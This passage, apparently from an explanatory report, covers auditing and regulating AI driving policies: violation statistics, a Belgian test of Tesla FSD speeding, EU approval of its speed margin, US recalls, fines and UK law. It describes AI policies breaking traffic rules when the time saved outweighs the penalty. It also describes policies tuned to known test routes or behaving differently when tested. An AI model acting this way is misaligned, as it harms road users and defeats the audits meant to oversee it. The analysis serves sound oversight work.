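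Without logs, the type of error offers some clues to its cause. A researcher at the University of Queensland (2026) who tested Tesla's system on the road for 100 days found that the car weaved from side to side almost every time it approached one small bridge. Weaving saves no time, so the road layout probably confused the software. An auditor can also check whether the errors occur in both directions. A car that misreads lights should sometimes stop at green, whereas a car that breaks rules to save time makes only errors that help it arrive sooner. One-sided errors are weaker evidence of this trade-off than they seem, because developers may deliberately make a system more likely to err in one direction.

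An auditor who can run the policy in a simulator can change what the policy perceives. If the policy still crosses when given the traffic light's correct colour, misreading the light cannot explain the crossing. Hiding the stop lines, as the Tartu researchers did, shows whether the policy was using them.

### How many approaches are enough

A car may complete a test without a single violation and still break the rule regularly. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of no violations in n independent approaches is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that keeps this chance at 5% or more is the 95% upper bound:

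(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 10,000 approaches with no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or about one in 3,300. A car that ran two lights in every 10,000 approaches, like policy A at the short wait, would show no violations in such a test about one time in seven.

To bring the upper bound on the violation rate down to one in 100,000, the auditor needs 300,000 red-light approaches without a violation. At 20 red lights an hour, that is 15,000 hours of driving, so the data for rare violations has to come from a simulator or a whole fleet.

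The approaches also have to be independent. A hundred passes through one junction on a sunny afternoon share the same signal and glare, so the auditor may learn little more from them than from a few. The bound also does not apply to conditions the test left out, such as snow or a broken traffic light.

### The Belgian road test

Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) summarises an external audit. Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, drove one new Tesla Model 3 for about 400 km over three days in July 2026. The systematic part of the test included 29 stretches of road with a 30 km/h limit in the Brussels region. The testers drove some of them repeatedly, for a total of 59 passes, according to Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu*.

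The car ran FSD in its Standard mode on dry roads. The testers had set the speed margin to zero and switched off Contextual Max Speed, a function that adjusts the maximum speed to the car's surroundings.

FSD exceeded the limit on 16 of the 29 stretches, or 55%. Johanna.be gives an average speed of 44 km/h for these, but Auto.cz explains that this is the average of the car's top speeds on each stretch. On clearly marked stretches with free-flowing traffic, the share rose to 59% and the average top speed to almost 46 km/h. In residential "home zones", where the limit is 20 km/h, the car drove too fast in 5 of 12 places.

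On about 90% of the 30 km/h stretches, the screen showed the supervising driver the wrong limit. In many cases the car read the sign correctly and briefly displayed 30, then switched to 50 and chose its speed accordingly. Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* reports that no new sign had appeared in between. In a control test, the sign reader of an ordinary Citroën C3 showed the correct limit on all the same stretches, so unclear signs are an unlikely cause.

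The speed margin cannot explain the speeding either, since the testers had turned it off. Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity* reports the same point from the European Transport Safety Council, which opposes the speed margin but treats the Belgian findings as a separate problem. The fault seems to occur after the car reads the sign but before it applies the limit. The software may have let old map data override the sign, or dropped the limit at the next junction even though a zone limit continues until a sign ends it. Both explanations are guesses, but either would be consistent with the car's average top speed, which was above the legal limit of 30 and below the displayed 50.

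This looks more like wrong information than a learned trade-off. The best check would be whether the car kept to 30 wherever it displayed 30, but the display was right on only about three stretches. All the tests were also on slow roads, where a wrong limit is almost certain to be too high. Testing on faster roads would show whether the car sometimes displays too low a limit and loses time as a result.

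The car also failed to show the correct speed limit on any of the six cycle streets in the test, and it repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists there, which Belgian law forbids. The supervising driver had to stop some of these attempts. Varying how much the car gains from overtaking would not reveal the cause. The car gains more by passing a slower cyclist, but it would also pass slower cyclists more often if it did not know about the ban. The auditor would need to know whether the car had recognised the street as a cycle street.

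Johanna.be found FSD generally cautious and courteous towards pedestrians and cyclists, often giving way when it should. This is some evidence against the idea that its policy puts the occupant's time above everyone else's interests.

Even if the 29 stretches had been a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 38% to 72%, but the testers chose them, so the uncertainty is greater. Counting by stretch may also make speeding look more frequent than it was. If a stretch counted whenever any pass was too fast, a car that sped on a third of its passes would be counted as speeding on about 56% of stretches after two independent passes over each. The test covered one car and one software version. It had no human drivers for comparison, so it cannot show whether FSD speeds more than people do on those streets, but displaying the wrong limits is a fault regardless of how people drive.

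### What different kinds of access reveal

Johanna.be could film the road and the screen but not see what the software had planned. The table shows what an auditor would gain from more access.

| What the auditor has | What it can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Video, measured speed and the car's display | How often the car breaks a rule, and in which conditions | What the car detected, except where the display shows it |
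| Vehicle logs | Whether the car read the signal correctly, what it planned and whether a person intervened | Why training produced that plan |
| The policy in a simulator | How its decisions change when only the wait, the traffic or a setting changes | How it behaves with real sensors and the rest of the car's software |
| The reward function and its weights | How much saved time outweighs a violation | Whether the policy learned this, and whether other software prevents it |

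An auditor who has the reward function can apply the checks by Knox and colleagues before any test drives. In the earlier red-light example, the formula implies that the car will wait through a 30-second light and run a 40-second one. The auditor can test that prediction in a simulator. If the car waits at both lights, either the policy has not learned the best strategy for its reward, or something outside the reward is preventing the car from running the longer one.

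Regulators can get more access than campaigners. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that first approved FSD in Europe, analysed data from cars driven in Europe and compared it with data from recent Teslas without the system. It also did more than 1,000 test runs of its own, according to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. Belga News Agency's *Belgium approves Tesla self-driving technology for public roads* reported that the Flemish mobility minister said her side needed only a shortened test because it had access to all the Dutch test data.

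The official Belgian test covered 5,000 km, and EVWire lists cycle streets and supplementary signs among the features it was designed to examine. Johanna.be found problems with cycle streets in less than a tenth of that distance. Either the official test missed them, or the authorities knew about them and approved the system anyway. Publishing the number of cycle streets tested and the violations on each would show which happened.

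### Secrecy, updates and familiar tests

Companies have commercial reasons to keep such details private. RDW says it normally does not comment on manufacturers' applications because the information is market-sensitive. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) complained in a letter to ministers that no public evidence supported RDW's claim that FSD benefits road safety when drivers use it correctly. ETSC has also cited a Reuters report that Tesla gave European regulators misleading safety data. An auditor who receives only finished statistics from the company cannot check whether they are misleading.

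An auditor can test a driving policy without the company publishing its reward function or network. The auditor could choose the test scenes, have the company run them and receive the full logs. The auditor would then publish the definition of each violation, the number of opportunities to commit it and the results, in addition to whatever the law requires the company to report. Repeating some scenes with an ordinary customer's car would help confirm that the company had tested the software it sells.

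Even a thorough audit goes out of date as the software changes. According to The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026), a spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry responded to the Belgian findings by calling FSD "a learning system" that adapts over time. If so, a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next. Waymo's trouble with school buses, for example, began with a particular software release.

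Since July, one update to Tesla's European software has cut the largest speed margin from 50% to 10% and made it reset to zero each time the car starts, according to UA.News' *Tesla limits speeding for driver-assistance system in Europe*. The Belgian testers had already set the margin to zero, so this change alone would not have altered their results.

Another update makes the on-screen speed-limit sign pulse red when the car exceeds the limit, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*. If the software compares the car's speed with the displayed limit, a car doing 44 in a 30 zone would give no warning while the screen showed 50. RDW tested the update on its track and on public roads and reported no negative consequences. Driving the 29 Brussels stretches again would show whether the original fault remains.

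Repeating a test has its own weakness, because a developer can tune a policy to known places and scenes. This can happen without any intent to cheat, since engineers who receive a list of failures naturally fix the places on it. Tesla has reportedly done so at the junction in Maryland where several of its cars ran red lights. Retesting at that junction would show an improvement even if the cars drove exactly as before everywhere else.

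Deliberate cheating is possible too. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. A driving policy could similarly learn to behave differently on a well-known test route.

Auditors can look for both problems by repeating some old scenes and drawing new ones at random from the same kinds of road. If a car that once sped on 16 of 29 stretches now speeds on none of them but on 15 of 29 new ones, the developer has corrected the speeding only on the stretches that were tested. The auditor should keep the new locations secret until the drive is over and replace them before the next software version arrives.

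## Regulation, fines and liability

Regulators can influence driving policies indirectly, by changing what a company gains or loses when its cars break traffic rules. Under the violation condition, a policy breaks a rule when the time saved is worth more than the expected penalty plus the expected harm of a crash. An authority that approves cars before sale can require the maker to remove an option, which prevents some violations however much time they would save. A regulator that acts after violations can force the company to correct them, but usually lets the company decide how. A fine makes violations cost the company money, but the company decides whether to increase the policy's penalty weight in response.

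### The Dutch approval of Tesla's speed margin

In the European Union, a national authority has to approve a car's driver assistance before the maker can sell it. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) did not fit the rules for such systems in UN Regulation 171. Tesla argued that its software is incompatible with "rules-based, deterministic regulations" because it plans a path by "continuous probabilistic optimization".

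The company therefore used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation. According to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026), this article allows a technology that existing rules don't permit if the applicant shows that it is at least as safe as those rules require. The Dutch authority RDW granted a provisional approval on 10 April 2026. It applied only in the Netherlands, but other member states could recognise it before the EU as a whole decided.

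The European version left out Mad Max and the other American driving profiles. It kept two functions that can take the car above the speed limit:

- Speed Offset, the speed margin, let the driver choose a percentage above the detected limit, up to 50%.
- Contextual Max Speed adjusts the car's maximum speed to its surroundings, including other traffic.

Traficom notes that a car with the margin set to 50% keeps adapting its speed to the situation, unlike ordinary cruise control, so it does not constantly drive 50% over the limit. Traficom also notes that the car cannot exceed the 120 km/h maximum on Finnish motorways.

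Traficom reports two reasons for keeping the margin. The software sometimes reads a limit as lower than it is, and the car would then drive too slowly unless the driver could raise its speed. Tesla also says that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic that exceeds it. According to the translation published by Tesla Mag (2026), RDW similarly said that the system may deviate from the limit when safety and traffic flow require it.

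The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because a percentage margin helps when the software reads the limit too low but makes the error worse when it reads too high. If the limit is 80 km/h and the software reads 50, a 50% margin helpfully lets the car reach 75. But the same margin also allows 75 when the limit is 30 and the software reads 50, as often happened in the Belgian test. Letting the driver correct the detected limit would fix low readings without making high ones worse.

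The second reason concerns traffic flow, but the setting does not check whether exceeding the limit is necessary for it in a given case. Traficom points out that the margin also allows deliberate speeding. Because speeding is very common in Finland, the agency expected it might be very common with this system too.

Tesla responds to such concerns by saying that the human driver is in control and can take over at any time, according to InsideEVs. Several governments accepted this. An Estonian official said that speeding remained a concern but that the country approved the system because the driver retains responsibility, according to TimesLIVE's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* (2026). The article also reported that Denmark's road authority holds the driver responsible for obeying speed limits. Holding the driver responsible determines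 who is fined for speeding, but it gives Tesla little reason to make the car drive more slowly.

### The claim that the margin breaches UN rules

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) holds that the speed margin was never legal. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), it called on the Commission and member states to reject both speed functions, but not the whole system.

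Its case against the margin rests on paragraph 5.3.7.4.9 of Regulation 171. As Auto.cz quotes it, the paragraph bars a system from letting the driver set a default offset that would raise the maximum speed above the determined limit. A percentage that the driver sets once and the car then adds to every limit seems to be such an offset.

The dispute therefore depends on whether the Article 39 exemption covered the margin, and ETSC says it did not. Tesla's summary of its five exemption requests gives ETSC some support, since none of them mentions a margin set by the driver. The fifth request would let the system adjust its maximum speed to the surrounding traffic, and Tesla's supporting evidence for it concerns "contextual speed determination". But a summary of requests is not the approval, and Traficom mentions further exemptions for parts of the law that do not fit a system built as a single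 network. RDW evidently considered the margin lawful, since it approved it.

### Taking a maximum speed from other traffic

ETSC objects to Contextual Max Speed for a different reason, and it is less definite that this function breaches Regulation 171. It accepts that a car may work out the speed limit from road layout, markings and other infrastructure, but not from the speed of other vehicles, because speeding drivers are poor evidence of what the law allows.

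Tesla's main evidence for the function is a set of 708 randomly selected European driving samples in which the system exceeded the detected limit. In 99.9% of them, the car went no faster than the fastest vehicle around it. This shows that the car seldom stood out from traffic, but the result would be just as good if a Tesla did 65 in a 50 zone where all the surrounding cars were also doing 65.

In July 2026, French transport minister Philippe Tabarot refused to allow Tesla's FSD because it could drive at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone if other traffic was going faster, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne*. France began its own road tests in September, after a video call between Tabarot and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk.

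The case for the function is stronger when the software cannot determine the speed limit. Traficom describes it as applying when the detected limit is uncertain or inaccurate, and other cars' speeds may then be better evidence than nothing. A cautious version could use those speeds only to lower the car's maximum, or to choose between plausible limits for that road.

### Germany's condition and the cut to 10%

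In a letter of 30 April, the Swedish Transport Administration recommended that Sweden vote against EU approval unless the margin was removed, and warned that systematic speeding by automated systems "risks undermining the legal framework". A spokesperson told Reuters that Sweden's representative would vote in favour only if the function was removed, but the agency that casts the vote said it was still forming its position.

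Germany asked for a smaller margin instead. Transport minister Steffen Bilger discussed the system with Musk on 9 September, according to mobiFlip's *Teslas Fahrassistent* (2026), and on 6 October he announced that Germany would support quick approval across Europe. He and Musk had agreed that the car could exceed the speed limit by at most 10% and that the driver would remain fully responsible. Tesla also offered to rename the system Tesla Assisted Driving, because the ministry found the old name somewhat misleading.

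The ministry reasoned that slightly exceeding the speed limit can make traffic flow more smoothly in some situations, according to MotorBox's *Tesla FSD, la Germania ora spinge per il via libera UE*. German authorities had previously criticised the speeding function. Vinzenz Glaser, a member of parliament for the Left party, accused Bilger of accommodating Musk.

On 3 November, RDW approved the changes, which it said were minor and requested by Tesla. The margin is now limited to 10% and resets to zero each time the car starts. Other speed-related functions are off by default, though RDW did not specify which ones. According to UA.News, a later update also requires the driver to scroll a control wheel upward to confirm any maximum speed above the displayed value.

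| Detected limit | Highest speed with a 50% margin | Highest speed with a 10% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 45 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 75 km/h | 55 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 150 km/h | 110 km/h |

The change greatly reduces the time an occupant can save by speeding. Over 10 km in a 50 km/h zone, driving at 75 km/h saves four minutes, while driving at 55 km/h saves about 65 seconds. The remaining risk is not trivial, since Elvik's estimate for urban roads implies about 28% more fatal crashes if all traffic drove 10% faster. The reset probably matters as much as the cap, because a driver who does nothing now gets a car with no margin above the speed limit.

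ETSC's legal objection applies to a margin of any size, since a paragraph that forbids an offset above the limit rules out 10% as well as 50%. Tesla could argue that a margin the driver has to choose on every trip is no longer a "default" offset, and a court or the EU committee might agree.

The 10% cap may also not prevent France's example of a car doing 70 in a 50 zone. RDW applied the cap to the margin that the driver sets. CNA's *Musk welcomes German backing for Tesla driver assistance tech* describes Germany's agreement as covering how far the system may exceed the limit for any reason. The car could still reach 70 if Contextual Max Speed can follow traffic at more than 10% over the limit once the driver turns it on.

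Tesla did not have to change its training objective to do any of this. The cap is a numerical limit around a learned policy, of the kind that Tesla had called incompatible with its approach, and the company could deliver it in a software update. It works because speed is a single number that software can restrict. A regulator can't fix a policy that fails to give way by lowering a percentage. The cap also relies on the detected limit, so a car that misreads a 30 limit as 50 can drive at 55 and still be within its margin.

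### The vote on EU approval

EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance system requires votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, which decides the matter, discussed the system in May, June and October 2026 without voting. Grassi reports in *Le système de conduite assistée de Tesla en Europe devra attendre* that the committee's next meeting was moved from 1 to 15 December. The agenda allows half an hour for the matter, "with possible vote".

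Twelve countries, including the Netherlands, had allowed the system nationally by late November. They have 28.6% of the EU's population, according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026), and Germany would bring the total to 47.1%. If France voted against, Tesla would also need the support of countries with about half of the remaining population. Tesla can't count on all twelve, because a country that recognised the Dutch approval may still vote no. In June, Estonia had not decided how to vote.

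If the committee rejected the Dutch approval, it would lapse after six months, and the national approvals based on it would end too, according to the Danish road authority. This threat puts far more pressure on Tesla than any speeding fine, and probably explains why the company gave up most of the margin before a vote.

ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* points out that an approval would require the Commission to propose matching changes to Regulation 171. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which any manufacturer could use the same technology. A compromise over one company's setting could therefore become the general rule on whether assisted cars may speed. ETSC objects that the committee decides on approval in private, with no formal opportunity for outsiders to comment.

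### How the US defect process works

No US authority approves driver-assistance systems before sale. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, but those standards include no test of whether software stops at red lights. NHTSA can act once there is evidence of a safety defect, which the law treats as an unreasonable risk of crashes or injury.

An NHTSA investigation usually starts with complaints, crash reports or a petition, which anybody can file. Investigators may then open a preliminary evaluation to gather information from the company. If the concern remains, they can upgrade the evaluation to an engineering analysis, with more detailed tests and comparisons. NHTSA can ask for a recall and, if the company refuses, order one after giving it a chance to respond. The company can challenge the order in court, but most companies recall their vehicles before a dispute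 reaches court.

Once a company decides that a safety defect exists, it must report the defect to NHTSA within five working days and offer owners a free remedy. Penalties for failing to report or fix a defect can exceed $100 million for a related series of violations. These penalties do not apply to each red light the company's cars run.

NHTSA's recall process can force a company to change how its cars behave, but it is poorly suited to trade-offs that a driving policy has learned. Tesla could remove its rolling stops by disabling one function. If a learned policy runs one red light in 5,000 because the penalty for doing so was weighted slightly too low in training, there may be no faulty function to find. NHTSA would also have to argue that one in 5,000 is an unreasonable risk, with no legal threshold to cite, and the company could reply that its cars crash less often than human drivers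 do.

A recall also leaves the company largely free to choose the remedy. It could retrain the policy with a larger penalty for violations, add a check outside the network, or write a special rule for the places where the violations occurred. Any of these may stop the recorded violations, but the special rule would leave the same trade-off in place everywhere else. NHTSA's review of Waymo's school-bus recall shows that the agency can re-examine a remedy when violations continue.

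ETSC's *US Tesla Full Self-Driving probe should be a wake-up call for Europe* called for Europe to have an equivalent capacity to investigate the risks of driver assistance independently. European authorities have some powers after approval. RDW continues to monitor the Tesla system and, for now, requires monthly instead of yearly reports. It can also investigate further or impose measures. A European authority tests each update before its release, as TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* notes, while in the United States an update can reach customers before any regulator has examined it.

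### California's notices and Texas's operator rule

Defect investigations cover a whole model or software version. Police normally handle individual traffic violations by ticketing the driver, but a driverless car has no driver to ticket, as the San Bruno police found.

Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to send a company a notice of noncompliance when one of its driverless cars appears to break a traffic law. The company must report the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 hours in some cases. The notice itself carries no fine, but the DMV can restrict or suspend the permits the company needs to operate driverless cars.

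A notice documents what would otherwise be an anecdote, recording the date, place and alleged violation. But the number of notices will be a poor measure of how well a policy drives, because a company that doubles its fleet will probably receive more even if its cars improve.

The short deadline also helps because the logs should still be intact. If the DMV asked for the light colour the vehicle detected and the path it planned with every red-light notice, it could distinguish misread lights from other causes within days.

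Texas law assigns responsibility more directly. Since 2017, the state has treated the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law while the system is engaged, whether or not anyone is in the car. A robotaxi company that owns its software can therefore be ticketed. Responsibility would be less clear if people bought their own driverless cars, because the manufacturer might only license the software to them. If the buyer counted as the system's owner, they could again be fined for violations caused by an occupant-centred objective they had no control over.

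A Texas law passed in 2025 also requires commercial driverless services to have state authorisation, which gives the state a stronger sanction than a ticket.

### When a fine is only a price

San Francisco issued Waymo 589 parking tickets in 2024, totalling $65,065, or about $110 each. Whether fines of this size are enough to change the cars' behaviour depends on what the company gains by parking illegally.

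Let B be the value to the company of one illegal stop, F the fine and q the chance of getting a ticket. If the company cares only about money, stopping illegally pays when

B > q·F.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an illegal stop near the passenger's door saves the car three minutes, worth $3 to the company, and that one such stop in 50 gets a $110 ticket. The expected fine is $110 ÷ 50 = $2.20 per stop, so the company gains an average of 80 cents per stop. To make illegal stops unprofitable, the city would have to raise the fine above $150 or ticket at least one stop in 36.

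A fine is only a price to a company that can predict it, expects to gain more than the fine, and faces no other consequences after paying. This may be acceptable for parking. If the expected fine equals the cost of the delay that an illegally parked car causes other people, the company has a reason to park illegally only when the benefit exceeds that cost. *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), by the legal scholar Robert Cooter, draws a related distinction between charging people for permitted acts and punishing them for forbidden ones.

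Passing a stopped school bus belongs in the second group. In Texas, a first conviction carries a fine of $500 to $1,250. Even at that maximum, fines for the 23 incidents documented in Austin by January 2026 would have totalled less than $29,000, but Waymo should not treat that as the price of saving time.

Fines can make violations more common. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini describe an experiment at ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late arrivals at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Parents apparently began to see lateness as a service they could buy. The result may not carry over to a company that already calculates costs, since guilt may restrain it less to begin with. It is still a reason not to assume that any fine is better than none.

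The company pays the $110 fine, so the fine changes how its cars drive only if the developer responds, for example by raising the penalty weight or marking bus stops as places where the car may not wait. If accountants pay the tickets as a routine expense and nobody tells the engineers, the policy's objective stays the same.

Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a record of violations gives regulators leverage that a small fine does not. Suppose that losing its permit would cost the company $50 million, and that each recorded violation raises the probability of that loss by one in 100,000. In the formula, this adds $500 to the $110 fine. The expected cost of an illegal stop in the parking example then rises from $2.20 to $12.20, and the company loses money on it.

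Losing a permit can cost a company even more than a fine. In October 2023, the California DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business. But the suspension followed a crash in which a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian, and the DMV also accused the company of withholding information about the crash. The case does not show that a regulator would suspend a permit over a long list of minor violations. If nobody expects a suspension for such violations, the threat of one adds little to the deterrent effect of the fine.

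Announcing a threshold would make the threat more believable. If the DMV reviewed any permit after a certain number of red-light notices per million miles, companies would know what to avoid. But a single threshold would have the same weakness as a constrained objective with one average limit, so serious violations, such as passing stopped school buses, would need their own thresholds.

### Paying for the harm

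Fines apply whether or not anyone gets hurt, but liability applies only when someone is injured, so it affects the harm term H in the violation condition. A company that has to compensate everyone its cars injure has a financial reason to include harm to pedestrians and cyclists in the driving policy's objective. But liability gives the company no reason to make its cars stop at a red light on an empty road, and it has little effect on harms too small to sue over, such as making a cyclist brake.

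With driver assistance, the company can argue that the supervising driver caused the crash, but courts do not always accept that as a complete defence. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a car using Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, drove through a junction and killed a woman. The driver had been looking for his phone and pressing the accelerator. The jury awarded about $243 million against Tesla, most of it punitive damages, and Tesla said it would appeal.

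One such award is larger than thousands of traffic fines combined, but a company can't easily convert it into a penalty weight. Large verdicts are rare and arrive years after the crash. By then the company has replaced the software several times, so the policy it adjusts in response may have little in common with the one that caused the harm.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires approval before use and imposes continuing responsibility afterwards. To be authorised as self-driving in Great Britain, a vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without a human controlling or monitoring it. The government must write a statement of safety principles that aims for these vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

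That standard is higher than average human driving, since average crash rates include people who are drunk, tired or distracted. It also makes it harder for a company to defend rule-breaking on the grounds that many people do it.

Under the Act, a vehicle counts as travelling legally if the risk that it commits a traffic infraction is acceptably low. This threshold resembles the limit d in a constrained objective. Its effect will depend heavily on whether officials apply it to a single average or check each rule and type of place separately.

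Every authorised vehicle needs an authorised self-driving entity, the company responsible for how it drives. While the vehicle drives itself, the person in the driver's seat, called the user-in-charge, is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. Services with no user-in-charge also need a licensed operator. If a vehicle commits infractions, the regulator can order the company to correct them, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Companies and senior managers can also be criminally liable for giving false safety information or leaving out important facts.

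This arrangement makes the company that writes the objective bear the consequences. The arrangement wouldn't apply to Tesla's supervised system, because a car that needs constant human monitoring can't qualify as self-driving under the Act.

The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it depends on detailed regulations. The government has aimed to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, and planned to allow small commercial pilots without a safety driver from spring 2026. The Act's effect on how cars drive can therefore only be predicted so far.

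### Whether developers must disclose the objective

None of these regimes expressly requires developers to publish their reward functions or penalty weights, though some authorities may see them in private. The UK regulator will be able to demand information from authorised companies, and NHTSA can request almost any relevant document during an investigation. RDW reports that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it. In its public account of the Tesla assessment, RDW describes test runs, driving data and statistics but does not mention the training objective.

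The closest legal requirement is in the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of high-risk AI systems to document, among other things, what a system is designed to optimise for and how its parameters matter. This does not apply directly to cars approved under the EU's vehicle regulation. The Act only requires the Commission to take such requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Even if those rules required the same documents, they would go to the authorities and not to the public.

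A disclosure rule would be most useful where the developer uses reinforcement learning with an explicit reward. A regulator could then calculate how long the wait at a red light has to be before running it scores higher than waiting, and ask the company to justify that threshold. With imitation learning there may be no penalty weight to disclose, and the regulator would need to know which recordings the developer used and how it removed illegal driving from them. A company could also disclose a sensible reward that its policy had failed to learn.

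Regulators could avoid part of this problem by asking the company for a claim about how its car behaves, as well as the formula. For each important rule, the company would state whether its car would break the rule if doing so saved enough time. If the company said its car never runs a red light to save time, the regulator could hold a test light on red for ten minutes and see whether the car waits.
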